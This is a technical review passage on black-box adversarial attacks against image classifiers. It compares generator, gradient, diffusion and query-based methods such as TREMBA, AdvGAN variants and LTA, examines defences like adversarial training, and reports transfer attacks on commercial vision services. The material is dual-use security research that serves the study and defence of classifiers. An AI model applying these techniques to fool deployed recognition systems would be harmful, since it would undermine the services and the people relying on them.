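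*Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding* (Huang and Zhang, 2019) combines a generator with this kind of search. Huang and Zhang objected that dynamic distillation needs many queries to adapt the surrogate to each new target. Their method, TREMBA, trains a generator on public models without querying the target, then uses queries to adjust the perturbation for each image.

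TREMBA's generator has two parts. An encoder E turns the image into a short list of numbers z, and a decoder D turns that list into a perturbation

δ = ε · tanh(D(z))

The tanh function lies between −1 and 1, so the perturbation stays within the L-infinity bound without clipping. Huang and Zhang trained the generator with the same kind of misclassification loss as AdvGAN, but their loss also rewarded perturbations that went some way past the surrogates' decision boundary, which helps the attack transfer.

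The attack on a new image starts from z = E(x) and queries the target with the resulting image. If that fails, it adds small random changes to z, queries the target with each result, and estimates the gradient with respect to z from the answers. The generator stays fixed. In one version, z has 512 numbers, so 50 random directions give a cosine of about 0.31 with the best direction in that space. Searching over 512 numbers is much easier than searching over 150,000 pixel values, provided the decoder can produce perturbations that fool the target.

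Huang and Zhang attacked four ImageNet networks with a perturbation bound of 8/255, using four other convolutional networks as surrogates. They included only images that the target had classified correctly, and counted each failed attack as 50,000 queries, the maximum allowed, when averaging. The table gives the range over the four targets. In the targeted attacks, the chosen class was tench, a fish.

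| Attack | What the surrogates provide | Targeted success | Average queries, targeted | Average queries, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Nothing | 94–98% | 10,276–14,418 | 872–1,255 |
| NES from a PGD perturbation | A starting point | 96–98% | 6,854–9,375 | 441–838 |
| P-RGF | Gradients to guide the search | 89–96% | 6,951–14,596 | 277–730 |
| P-RGF from a PGD perturbation | A starting point and gradients | 92–98% | 2,262–10,048 | 130–806 |
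| TREMBA | A generator to search within | 96–99% | 853–1,210 | 61–183 |

TREMBA needed roughly a tenth as many queries as NES. Huang and Zhang believe this is because its perturbations contain patterns that many models associate with the chosen class, such as fish scales. But the surrogates were well suited to these targets. All eight networks were convolutional and came pretrained from public sources, and the generator learned from 49,000 ImageNet images. An attacker with less suitable data or models might save far fewer queries. TREMBA also needs a separate generator for each chosen class, as AdvGAN does.

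A surrogate can also mislead the search. On MNIST, P-RGF succeeded on only 40% to 90% of images and took between 8,289 and 29,692 queries, while NES succeeded on over 90% and took between 1,183 and 5,428. P-RGF had done better than NES in most of the ImageNet tests. One likely reason for the difference is that MNIST digits have few pixels, so NES can estimate gradients with few queries, and a surrogate's gradient, which may be wrong, helps less.

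### Other ways to combine surrogates and queries

Later methods use queries to adjust different parts of the attack. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes CGAttack, which learns a distribution of adversarial perturbations from surrogates, then keeps some of the distribution's parameters fixed and updates the rest using the target's outputs. It also describes MCGAttack, which trains a generator on many surrogates so that a few queries are enough to adapt it to a new target. Both methods correct the generator directly, whereas dynamic distillation corrects the surrogate and then uses it to correct the generator. BASES, which *RobustBlack* tested, leaves a group of surrogates unchanged and uses the target's outputs to set how much weight each one gets.

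A surrogate can also narrow the search. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco et al., 2025) uses a local surrogate to find the regions of an image that matter most to its classification. Its attack, ECLIPSE, then estimates the target's gradient only in those regions. If they cover a fifth of the image, the search has a fifth as many pixel values to explore. Because the surrogate only selects the regions, the attack needs the two models to rely on similar parts of the image, which is probably a weaker requirement than aligned gradients.

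In *ATLAS-AL*, Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026) refit a surrogate to the target's answers in every round, but use it only to choose the next queries. They aim to audit a model by finding many different failures. ATLAS searches the inputs of an image generator for pictures of one class that the target assigns to another, so it has no small perturbation bound. Every failure it reports is an image that the target itself has misclassified.

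ATLAS also corrects its surrogate by reserving some queries for random points. It trains a second model to predict the surrogate's errors at those points, then subtracts the predicted errors from the surrogate's predictions. In tests on artificial functions with 100 inputs, using 50 of 650 queries for this raised a combined measure of precision and recall from 0.16 to 0.32 on one function and from 0.003 to 0.29 on another. Using 375 queries left too few for the search, and the score on the first function fell to 0.03.

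With 650 queries per pair of classes, ATLAS found at least one failure for 95% to 100% of pairs on an ordinary MNIST classifier and on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. BayesOpt, a direct attack that stops at its first success, was faster. It took an average of 36 to 102 queries to succeed, while ATLAS took 83 to 164 to reach its first success. Gibson and colleagues found that ATLAS's advantage was that its failures were more varied, which helps an auditor but not an attacker who needs only one.

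*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses no surrogate. The attack converts an image into the noisy internal representation of a diffusion model, which then reconstructs the image in steps. After each step, the attack queries the target and adjusts the representation to make an error more likely. With 720 queries per image, it reduced the average accuracy of eleven targets to 12.1%. The best transfer-based attack reduced it to 17.7% without any queries.

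The 720 queries therefore lowered accuracy by only 5.6 percentage points more than transfer alone. The resulting images were also closer to real ones by a standard statistical measure. But both results are limited evidence about small perturbations, since Chen and colleagues don't limit how far the final image may differ from the original.

### When a surrogate saves queries

Whether a distilled surrogate saves queries depends mainly on the number of images the attacker wants to perturb. If training the surrogate takes Q queries and a direct attack takes c queries per image, the surrogate uses fewer queries only after Q/c images. On one of Huang and Zhang's MNIST targets, NES took an average of 4,380 queries per image and TREMBA 1,064. If dynamic distillation takes 110,000 queries, as in the earlier example, it uses fewer queries than NES after about 25 images and fewer than TREMBA after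 about 100. These direct attacks were untargeted, and the attacker would need a separate generator for each target class.

By the same formula, reducing Q makes a surrogate worthwhile after fewer images. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) reports that querying the target with specially blended images cut the number of queries by a factor of ten. With that reduction, a surrogate that became worthwhile after 100 images would do so after ten.

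An attacker who can use a public model as the surrogate doesn't have to train it with queries. This is especially useful with hard labels, where direct attacks need many queries. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used CLIP, a public model that matches images with captions, to make a starting perturbation for a hard-label attack on ResNet-50. The attack had to make ResNet-50 predict a chosen class, with the perturbation bounded by 16/255. The CLIP starting point cut the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350, and half of the images needed no more than 12.

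The number of queries varied widely around the average. If half of the images took at most 12 queries, the others must have averaged about 4,700. The attack needed few queries when the surrogate's perturbation nearly transferred, but a long search when it did not. An attacker who can choose among many images could try a dozen queries on each and abandon the difficult ones, but may need thousands to fool the target on one particular image.

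## Can a generator fool models it has never queried?

An attacker who can't query the target can train a generator against a public pretrained classifier. This is harder than attacking through a distilled surrogate, because the public classifier hasn't been fitted to the target and the attacker never finds out which perturbations fail. AdvGAN and *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), by Poursaeed and colleagues, showed that a generator can produce an adversarial image in a single pass. Later designs mostly keep that scheme and change the training so that the perturbations also work on other models.

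### Training for models the generator never sees

AdvGAN's misclassification loss depends only on the surrogate's class scores. A network computes these scores in its last layer from features that earlier layers detect, such as edges, textures and parts of objects. Two networks can detect similar features but weigh them differently. The loss therefore trains the generator to attack the features the surrogate weighs most heavily, which the target may hardly use.

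A generator called LTP attacks the features instead. If φ(x) is the surrogate's feature map for the image x, meaning the outputs of one of its intermediate layers, LTP learns perturbations δ that maximise

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖

This loss doesn't depend on how the surrogate weighs its features, so the generator also disturbs some that matter more to other classifiers. Wang and colleagues found that targeted gradient attacks also transferred better when they worked on intermediate features instead of final scores.

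Naseer and colleagues' 2019 cross-domain attack, which the benchmark calls CDTP, can train its generator on paintings or cartoons and then use it to perturb ImageNet photographs. Its loss is relativistic, meaning that it compares the surrogate's response to the perturbed image with its response to the original. This helps with unfamiliar images. A classifier trained on photographs might give a cartoon dog only a 30% probability of being a dog before the attack, so a low probability afterward would not show that the perturbation had any effect. The generator's raw output has no size limit, and a projection then brings it within the bound.

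For targeted attacks, AdvGAN's loss only requires the chosen class to have the highest score. Naseer and colleagues proposed a stricter condition in 2021. Their method, transferable targeted perturbations (TTP), trains the generator to make the surrogate's output for a perturbed image match its output for real images of the chosen class, as measured by the KL divergence. A real photograph of a tench probably raises the scores of other fish too, and a perturbation that reproduces this whole pattern of scores is more likely to contain features that other classifiers associate with a tench. TTP also trains on perturbed copies of augmented images and adds a loss term that compares the similarities between neighbouring images.

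Another design, M3D, trains the generator against two surrogate classifiers at once. It is based on the argument that transfer depends on how often the attack fails on the surrogates and on how much the surrogates can disagree. The generator therefore minimises both the classification loss and the disagreement between the two classifiers. If a perturbed image fools only one classifier, it has probably exploited a quirk of that classifier.

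The benefit of using several surrogates is clearest for gradient attacks, because the benchmark tested nearly the same attack with one surrogate and with four. Iterated FGSM with momentum fooled four transformers on an average of 23% of images when it used ResNet-50 alone, and 54% when it used ResNet-50 together with three other convolutional networks, even though none of the surrogates was a transformer.

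### Generators against gradient attacks

Wang and colleagues also tested generators, using the same images and perturbation bound as for the gradient attacks. The table shows the generators' untargeted success rates, averaged over seven undefended models: three convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin).

| Attack | Kind | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets | ViT alone |
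|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | Generator | 99.0% | 78.9% | 53.5% |
| CDTP | Generator | 97.8% | 60.8% | 38.3% |
| DSVA | Generator | 90.0% | 53.0% | 56.3% |
| GE-AdvGAN | Generator | 86.7% | 23.8% | 18.1% |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion model | 49.9% | 41.7% | 30.7% |
| Iterated FGSM with momentum | Gradient | 49.6% | 22.8% | 14.5% |
| PGN | Gradient | 86.8% | 67.3% | 50.1% |
| MEF | Gradient | 93.6% | 81.6% | 68.4% |
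| OPS | Gradient | 98.7% | 94.8% | 90.6% |

DSVA trains its generator on the features of two transformers trained on unlabelled images. GE-AdvGAN, a descendant of AdvGAN, updates its generator with gradients from several frequency-altered copies of each perturbed image. PGN and MEF search for flat peaks in the surrogate's loss, and OPS computes gradients under many random transformations and perturbations.

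The best generator and the best gradient attack both fool convolutional targets nearly every time. On transformers, the gradient attack OPS leads the generator LTP by 16 percentage points, and on ViT in particular by 37. But the generators are far ahead of older gradient attacks, so comparing a new generator only with momentum FGSM will make it look stronger than it is.

Success also falls more steeply for generators as the target becomes less like a convolutional network. GE-AdvGAN and PGN both fooled convolutional targets about 87% of the time, but GE-AdvGAN fooled transformers only 24% of the time, compared with 67% for PGN. CDTP fooled Visformer, which combines convolutional and transformer layers, on 91.6% of images, but ViT on only 38.3%. This is probably because these generators learn patterns that convolutional networks in general are sensitive to. DSVA's results fit this explanation,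 since its generator learned from transformer features and did slightly better than LTP on ViT, but much worse on every other target.

The choice of surrogate may account for part of these differences. The benchmark uses ResNet-50 as its default surrogate, but no surrogate is listed for the generator results. GE-AdvGAN fooled ResNet-50 on 68.1% of images and VGG-16 on 90.1%, which would be odd if it had trained on ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues also warn that comparisons between categories can mislead, since an attacker can combine methods from several of them. The strongest gradient attacks compute gradients at many altered copies of each image, whereas a trained generator needs only one pass. An attacker with millions of images and a convolutional target would lose little by choosing LTP.

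Targeted attacks are harder for both kinds. Here the gradient attacks ran for 300 steps per image instead of ten:

| Attack | Kind | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets | ViT alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3D | Generator | 76.0% | 51.3% | 32.5% |
| TTP | Generator | 52.3% | 24.7% | 8.0% |
| AIM | Generator | 36.9% | 22.5% | 12.2% |
| Logit attack | Gradient | 19.6% | 10.8% | 2.4% |
| Everywhere attack | Gradient | 60.5% | 49.1% | 23.0% |
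| L2T | Gradient | 82.8% | 73.7% | 41.5% |

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so hardly any of these successes can be accidental. AIM gives its generator an extra image that represents the chosen class, while the Logit attack raises the surrogate's score for that class. The Everywhere attack feeds the surrogate many local regions of the image at once. On both groups of targets, M3D had a higher average than all nine gradient attacks in the benchmark that change the input images or the loss specifically for targeted use. Everywhere was the strongest of the nine. But L2T, which learns the best combination of image transformations at each step and was designed for untargeted attacks, beat M3D on both groups.

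### NODE-AdvGAN

Some recent designs keep AdvGAN's loss and discriminator and change the generator itself. Xie, Wu and He (2024), in *NODE-AdvGAN*, start from the observation that iterated gradient attacks transform an image gradually, whereas AdvGAN's generator does it in one jump. They replace the generator with a neural ordinary differential equation, in which a network F gives the rate at which the image v changes over a notional time t:

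dv/dt = F(v, t), with v(0) = x

The adversarial image is v at the end time T = 0.05, before clipping to the permitted bound. In practice, a computer approximates this in N equal steps:

vₖ₊₁ = vₖ + (T/N) · F(vₖ, tₖ)

With N = 5, each step adds 0.01 times the network's output. The formula resembles PGD, but F is a learned network of six convolutional layers, not a gradient. Every step uses the same six layers, with the time as an extra input.

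In a variant called NODE-AdvGAN-T, Xie and colleagues also clip perturbations more tightly during training (to 10/255) than at test time (to 15/255). They suggest that the tighter bound forces the generator to learn more general features.

A simpler possible explanation is that the test allowed larger changes than training did. Like AdvGAN's, their misclassification loss stops having an effect once an image crosses the surrogate's decision boundary. A generator that learns to cross it with changes of 10/255 can go well past it when larger changes are allowed. If the generator's raw output for a pixel is 14/255, for example, training cuts it to 10/255 but the test leaves it unchanged. The published image quality figures show that test changes did exceed the training bound. For the generator trained on VGG-16, the root-mean-square change on CIFAR-10 was about 11/255, which would be impossible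 if every change were limited to 10/255.

The experiments cover two datasets of small images, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and six convolutional networks. The table gives the average untargeted success on CIFAR-10 over the five networks other than the surrogate, next to the better of two gradient attacks that use momentum:

| Surrogate | Best momentum attack | AdvGAN | NODE-AdvGAN | NODE-AdvGAN-T |
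|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 58.2% | 51.0% | 53.7% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 84.3% | 84.8% | 86.5% | 88.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 60.0% | 70.7% | 78.0% | 85.6% |

The differential equation alone raised success rates by about 2 to 7 percentage points, but the training bound mattered more with two of the three surrogates. For example, when attacks were transferred from VGG-16 to ResNet-34, AdvGAN succeeded on 45.58% of images, NODE-AdvGAN on 45.59% and NODE-AdvGAN-T on 71.15%. Xie and colleagues also improved the original AdvGAN by tightening its training bound, so most of the benefit may be available without a differential equation.

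A real attacker might not find the right training bound so easily. Xie and colleagues trained on VGG-16 and chose a bound of 10/255 because it worked best against VGG-19, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-169, which they then used again as test targets. An attacker with no access to the target could only tune the bound on other public models. But the same bound also raised success by an average of 18 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST, which they had not used to choose it.

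Similarity between architectures mattered here too, even though every network was convolutional. NODE-AdvGAN-T generators trained on VGG-16 fooled VGG-19 on 95.6% of CIFAR-10 images and DenseNet-169 on 62.5%.

When targeted attacks were transferred from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-18, NODE-AdvGAN-T had an average success rate of 89.8%, compared with 65.0% for AdvGAN. AdvGAN's success rate ranged from 9% to 93% depending on the target class, so chance in training probably affects any comparison based on one generator per class.

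Oddly, NODE-AdvGAN-T did worse on ResNet-18 from the same surrogate when any wrong class counted (82.6%) than when the attack was targeted, and AdvGAN did only slightly better (67.9%). Every targeted success on an image from another class is also an untargeted success, so NODE-AdvGAN-T's untargeted generator must have learned its easier task badly. The published loss may explain this. As printed, it reaches zero only when the correct class has the lowest score, but an untargeted attack needs just one other class to score higher than the correct one. If the code follows the formula, the untargeted generators were trained on a harder problem than necessary.

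### PAR-AdvGAN

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PAR-AdvGAN*, also build the perturbation in steps, but each step can see both the current image and the original. Running AdvGAN's generator repeatedly on its own output doesn't work well, because it treats each result as a fresh image. If every pass may change a pixel by 8/255, three passes can change it by 24/255. PAR-AdvGAN's generator takes the latest image xₜ₋₁ and the original x₀, and adds a further perturbation:

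xₜ = clip( xₜ₋₁ + G(xₜ₋₁, x₀) )

Its loss combines four terms. One rewards misclassification, measured by cross-entropy, and another rewards fooling the discriminator. The third penalises the L2 size of the latest step. The fourth penalises the L2 distance from the original image, which prevents many small steps from adding up to a large change. Unlike AdvGAN's misclassification loss, cross-entropy has no cut-off at the decision boundary.

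Zhang and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images at three perturbation sizes. The table averages their results at the largest size over the targets without adversarial training, all of them convolutional:

| Surrogate | Best gradient attack | AdvGAN | PAR-AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 60% | 76% | 83% |
| Inception-v4 | 71% | 64% | 84% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 73% | 90% | 75% |
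| ResNet-50 | 73% | 24% | 72% |
| ViT-B/16 | 75% | 79% | 83% |

PAR-AdvGAN was more consistent than AdvGAN, but not always better. With Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate, it trailed AdvGAN by 16 percentage points. With ResNet-50, a gradient attack that randomly resizes and pads the image did slightly better than PAR-AdvGAN, and led by more at the two smaller sizes. PAR-AdvGAN has the higher published average for ResNet-50 because of its results on the adversarially trained targets.

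Perturbation size had no consistent effect on its gain over AdvGAN. From the smallest size to the largest, the gain fell from 28 points to 6 with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, but rose from 28 to 48 with ResNet-50.

AdvGAN's results make it an unreliable baseline. Its success ranges from 24% to 90% depending on the surrogate, and with ResNet-50 its average success was lower at the largest perturbation size than at the smallest. This inconsistency suggests that some of the AdvGAN generators trained badly. The first set of AdvGAN figures for the ViT surrogate is also identical, for every target, to the figures for a gradient attack, probably because of a copying error.

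In the ViT experiment, the transformer was the surrogate and the targets were convolutional, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as evidence that PAR-AdvGAN transfers to transformers. Their experiments, like those on NODE-AdvGAN, therefore did not test the harder direction, from a convolutional network to a transformer, where most of the benchmark's generators did worst.

Not counting training time, both designs were faster than every gradient attack in their speed tests. PAR-AdvGAN produced 335 images per second with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, against 177 for single-step FGSM and 43 for the momentum version. NODE-AdvGAN took 1.08 seconds for 10,000 small images, nine times as long as AdvGAN but less than half as long as FGSM.

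### Diffusion models and latent spaces

A diffusion model has already learned what photographs look like, so it might replace both the generator and the discriminator. DiffAttack uses one this way. For each image, it searches for a version that fools the surrogate. The search takes place in the diffusion model's latent space, a compressed representation from which the model can reconstruct a picture. DiffAttack also keeps the model's internal attention maps close to those for the original image, to preserve the picture's structure.

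The benchmark suggests that diffusion models have not displaced trained generators. DiffAttack fooled convolutional and transformer targets with about half as many images as LTP did. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, tested DiffAttack separately with a ResNet-50 surrogate and got almost the same results, including 50.6% on VGG-16 and 29.4% on ViT. It was also slow, taking 68 seconds per image on their hardware. However, LTP and CDTP are not generative adversarial networks in the original sense, because they train against a pretrained classifier rather than a discriminator that learns alongside the generator.

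Shaar and colleagues propose a simpler way to use a diffusion model, which they call LTA. It borrows only the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, and trains nothing new. The encoder turns the image x into a latent code z, and the decoder turns a code back into an image, Dec(z). For each image, the attack takes 150 gradient steps on z to minimise

−E[ L(f(r(Dec(z))), y) ] + λ · mean over pixels of max(0, |Dec(z) − x| − ε)

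Here f is the surrogate, L is the cross-entropy, and r randomly resizes and crops the image so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one exact image size. The second term penalises pixels that change by more than ε = 16/255. Every ten steps, the attack also smooths the change in the code. The decoder tends to turn small changes in the code into broad, smooth changes in the image. Shaar and colleagues argue that different architectures are more likely to share a weakness to these changes than to fine noise.

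With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, they compared LTA with DiffAttack and two gradient attacks on intermediate features, P2FA and BFA. The size column gives the root-mean-square change in brightness levels out of 255, converted from their image quality figures:

| Attack | Other convolutional targets | Transformer targets | ViT alone | Size of change | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTA | 90.9% | 86.5% | 71.3% | 20 | 38 |
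| P2FA | 94.5% | 68.1% | 39.4% | 11 | 23 |
| BFA | 91.6% | 72.8% | 49.5% | 12 | 2 |
| DiffAttack | 50.0% | 41.9% | 29.4% | 17 | 68 |

LTA lost only about 4 percentage points between convolutional and transformer targets, while P2FA lost 26. But LTA's perturbations were much larger. Their root-mean-square change averaged 20 levels, so some pixels must have changed by more than the 16-level limit that the gradient attacks stayed within. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, LTA fooled ViT on 93.7% of images, but the average change was 29 levels.

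The bound fails because it is only a weak penalty. With λ = 10, exceeding the limit by four levels at every pixel incurs a penalty of 10 × 4/255 = 0.16, which the attack can easily offset by raising the cross-entropy from 4 to 5. Shaar and colleagues' own tests also suggest that the bound has little effect, since average success stayed between 89.5% and 89.9% when they changed ε from 4/255 to 32/255.

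The autoencoder itself causes some of the change. Encoding and decoding an image without attacking it changed pixels by about 13 levels but caused errors on only 10.2% of images, so LTA's success can't come from poor reconstruction alone. However, without random resizing and cropping, LTA changed pixels by about 18 levels and had an average success rate of 81.9%, slightly below P2FA's 83.4%. Showing that smooth changes transfer better would require comparing LTA with gradient attacks at the same perturbation size.

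LTA's larger changes were not easier to notice than P2FA's. Shaar and colleagues showed eight participants single images and asked whether each was original or modified. The participants judged 91.5% of the unaltered images to be original, compared with 57.0% of DiffAttack's, 19.0% of LTA's and 11.5% of P2FA's. DiffAttack's advantage is therefore in appearance, although participants still judged its images to be modified far more often than unaltered ones.

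## How do these attacks fare against defended and deployed systems?

AdvGAN's most quoted result, 92.76%, is a defended network's accuracy under attack, not the attack's success rate, so AdvGAN fooled the network on at most 7.24% of the images.

### The MNIST challenge

The figure comes from a public contest that Mądry and colleagues ran in 2017. They defended an MNIST network with adversarial training based on PGD, published its architecture and training code, and kept its weights secret. Entrants could change each pixel of the 10,000 test images by at most 0.3, and the entry that reduced the network's accuracy the most won. The table shows AdvGAN and four of the seven other entries.

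| Attack | Accuracy the network kept | Images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN | 92.76% | 724 |
| PGD on three adversarially trained copies | 93.54% | 646 |
| FGSM on an undefended network | 96.08% | 392 |
| PGD on an undefended network | 96.81% | 319 |
| PGD on one adversarially trained network | 97.79% | 221 |

The network misclassified 724 images under AdvGAN, 78 more than under the runner-up. Some of these errors occur without any attack, but probably no more than 221, the total under the weakest entry. AdvGAN therefore probably caused at least 500 or so.

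After the contest, Mądry and colleagues released the weights and collected white-box attacks on the same network. One run of PGD with 100 steps reduced accuracy to 92.52%, and 50 runs from random starting points reduced it to 89.62%. The best attack, submitted in 2021, reduced it to 88.00%. AdvGAN's black-box entry therefore lowered accuracy nearly as much as a single PGD run using the network's own gradients, but even the best white-box attack failed on about seven images in eight.

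Xiao and colleagues also report that a white-box AdvGAN attack left 88.93% accuracy on a different network, a second adversarially trained model whose weights Mądry and colleagues had published. On that model, FGSM left 95.23% accuracy, PGD 93.66% and an optimisation attack 91.69%. AdvGAN's lead of 4.7 percentage points over PGD may be partly due to a weak baseline, because random restarts improved PGD by 2.9 points on the secret network and Xiao and colleagues do not mention using any.

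The contest result is not evidence for dynamic distillation either. Xiao and colleagues do not explain how they trained the winning generator, and the organisers returned the network's predictions only by email, which would make thousands of rounds of queries impractical. Every entrant could instead train close copies of the target, because they all knew its architecture, training method and training data, which is more than most attackers know about a real system.

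### AdvGAN against adversarially trained models

Xiao and colleagues also tested AdvGAN on networks that they had defended with FGSM, PGD, or ensemble adversarial training, the last of which also uses perturbations from other networks. The targets were MNIST model B and a CIFAR-10 ResNet. The table gives the black-box success rates.

| Dataset | Defence | FGSM | Optimisation | AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
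| MNIST | FGSM adversarial training | 3.1% | 3.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST | Ensemble adversarial training | 2.5% | 3.4% | 10.3% |
| MNIST | PGD adversarial training | 2.4% | 2.5% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM adversarial training | 13.58% | 10.8% | 15.96% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble adversarial training | 10.49% | 9.6% | 12.47% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD adversarial training | 22.96% | 21.70% | 24.28% |

AdvGAN has the highest success rate in every row, but it had an advantage because its surrogate was trained on the target's outputs. The other two attacks used perturbations made on a different network (model A for MNIST, Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10) without querying the target. A fair test would also have run FGSM and the optimisation attack on AdvGAN's distilled surrogate.

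The defences removed most of AdvGAN's success. Against the undefended model B, dynamic distillation had reached 90.1%.

On CIFAR-10, even the remaining success may consist mostly of images that the defended network misclassifies without any attack. Xiao and colleagues do not say whether they count such images, but their figures suggest that they do. Against the ResNet with PGD adversarial training, FGSM scored 22.8% with perturbations made on an undefended ResNet and 22.96% with perturbations made on a Wide ResNet. Changing the architecture normally weakens an attack, so a rate that barely changes probably reflects the network's ordinary errors. The lowest rate of any attack on this network was 21.4%. If that is its ordinary error rate, AdvGAN's black-box attack added only 2.9 percentage points. MNIST classifiers make few ordinary errors, so AdvGAN's lead of 8 to 10 points over FGSM there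 is more likely to be real.

The black-box attack on the defended versions of model B also did better than the semi-white-box one. Generators trained on the undefended model B's own gradients succeeded on 5.8% to 7.2% of images, compared with 10.3% to 12.2% for those trained on a distilled surrogate. The surrogate had model C's architecture, and generators trained on model C itself also did unusually well against defended networks. Perhaps generators learn more general perturbations when trained on that architecture, and model C is not especially fragile.

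All of these tests assume an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Xiao and colleagues made the perturbations for the undefended network and then tried them on the defended one. They argue, fairly, that an attack that succeeds without this knowledge must be strong. But a failed attack reveals little about the defence, because a real attacker would query the defended network and distil it instead. Dynamic distillation was designed for this situation, but Xiao and colleagues did not test it there.

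### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training in 2017 to protect networks from transferred attacks. FGSM adversarial training trains a network on perturbations that follow its own gradient. The network can reduce its loss on them either by becoming harder to fool or by distorting its loss near each image so that its gradient no longer points to harmful changes. This distortion does not protect the network from an attacker who computes gradients on a different network.

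The defence therefore adds perturbations from networks that the training can't influence. In Xiao and colleagues' version, the defended network learned from three kinds of image:

- unaltered images
- images perturbed with FGSM on the network itself, in its current state
- images perturbed with FGSM on two undefended networks with other architectures

AdvGAN's black-box success rate was lowest against ensemble adversarial training on both datasets. But on CIFAR-10, this may only be because ensemble adversarial training reduced the network's accuracy on unperturbed images less than the other defences did. The success rate of the optimisation attack, the weakest of the three, roughly indicates each defended network's error on those images. AdvGAN's success rate was higher by 2.9 percentage points with ensemble adversarial training, 2.6 with PGD adversarial training and 5.2 with FGSM adversarial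 training. By this measure, ensemble and PGD adversarial training are about equally good.

The main limitation is that the defender has to guess which surrogates and perturbations the attacker will use. Two undefended networks and a single-step attack cover only a small part of the possibilities, and a generator's perturbations may look quite different from those of a single-step attack.

### Newer attacks on defended models

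Transfer attacks have improved greatly since AdvGAN, and they have affected some defences much more than others. Wang and colleagues tested perturbations from an undefended ResNet-50 on five defences for ImageNet classifiers. One was adversarial training, and another was randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. The other three try to remove the perturbation before classification. HGD and NRP use a trained network for this, and DiffPure uses a diffusion model. GRA is one of the stronger gradient attacks in the benchmark.

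| Target | Iterated FGSM | With momentum | With momentum and variance tuning | GRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, undefended | 36.5% | 57.9% | 70.8% | 84.6% |
| Adversarial training | 39.7% | 40.6% | 41.9% | 49.7% |
| Randomised smoothing | 26.2% | 27.4% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| HGD | 5.9% | 17.9% | 47.5% | 73.6% |
| NRP | 42.3% | 58.5% | 61.3% | 75.4% |
| DiffPure | 8.7% | 13.3% | 22.9% | 41.3% |

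These rates count every misclassified image, so adversarial training looks worse than it is. Its rate barely changes from the weakest attack to momentum with variance tuning, which suggests that most of the 39.7% is ordinary error. If all of those errors are ordinary, GRA fooled the classifier on only about a sixth of the images it would otherwise have got right. HGD was nearly immune to iterated FGSM but failed on almost three quarters of the images under GRA, so the tests of a few years ago would not have revealed its weakness.

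This comparison overstates the protection that adversarial training gives, because all the perturbations came from an undefended surrogate. Perturbations from robust surrogates do far more damage to robust targets. In tests by Awad and colleagues, a robust convolutional target kept 9.0% accuracy when the surrogate was also robust and convolutional. Those attacks allowed changes eight times as large as the ones used in the targets' training, so they do not show that the targets fail against changes of the size they were trained on.

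Attackers can also use queries instead of gradients against a robust target. Square Attack, which uses only the target's outputs, reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' secret MNIST network to 88.25%, within 0.25 percentage points of the best white-box attack on the leaderboard. Adversarial training limited what any attacker could do to this network, but hiding its gradients would have added little protection.

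### Commercial vision services

Attackers of commercial services don't know the training data or architecture, and the services' labels differ from the surrogate's. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested such attacks on Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba's Aliyun. For object classification, they combined different surrogates, training methods and nine attack algorithms into 180 settings and applied each to 200 photographs, producing 36,000 perturbed images. They did the same for recognising gender from faces, which Google did not offer.

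For object classification, the surrogates were trained on roughly 4,000 ImageNet images in ten classes, although some had been pretrained on the full dataset. The attacker never queried the target to improve the surrogate or the perturbation.

Success was hard to define because each service returns several labels with confidence scores. For one photograph of a baseball, AWS returned "sports" at 91.7%, "sphere" at 86.7% and "baseball" at 78.9%. Mao and colleagues listed by hand the labels they would accept for each class. They ignored labels with confidence below 50% on Google and AWS and below 10% on Baidu and Aliyun, and counted an image as misclassified if no acceptable label remained. They also recorded how often the service returned the surrogate's wrong class, which can happen even when the correct label is present.

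| Service | Misclassified, average over ResNet surrogates | Surrogate's wrong class returned | Misclassified, FGSM on VGG-16 (estimate) | Misclassified, selected random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 45% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 42% | 36.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% | 29% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 30% | 25.4% |

(The estimates add up the effects that the paper's regression assigns to the service, the attack and the surrogate.)

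The averages are the success rates an attacker could expect from picking a setting at random. They are far below the 79% to 98% that Papernot and colleagues achieved on hosted digit classifiers, but those targets were simple, and the surrogates were trained on the targets' outputs.

For the last column, Mao and colleagues brightened or darkened every pixel value at random by a tenth of the full range, and repeated this until the result fooled the surrogate or they had tried 1,000 times. This noise did not follow any gradient, yet it beat the average attack on every service by 9 to 19 percentage points. FGSM on VGG-16, apparently with the same limit per pixel, beat the noise by only 5 to 12 points. Much of the damage therefore came from the size of the perturbation rather than its direction. A tenth of the range is about 25 brightness levels, three times what AdvGAN could use on CIFAR-10.

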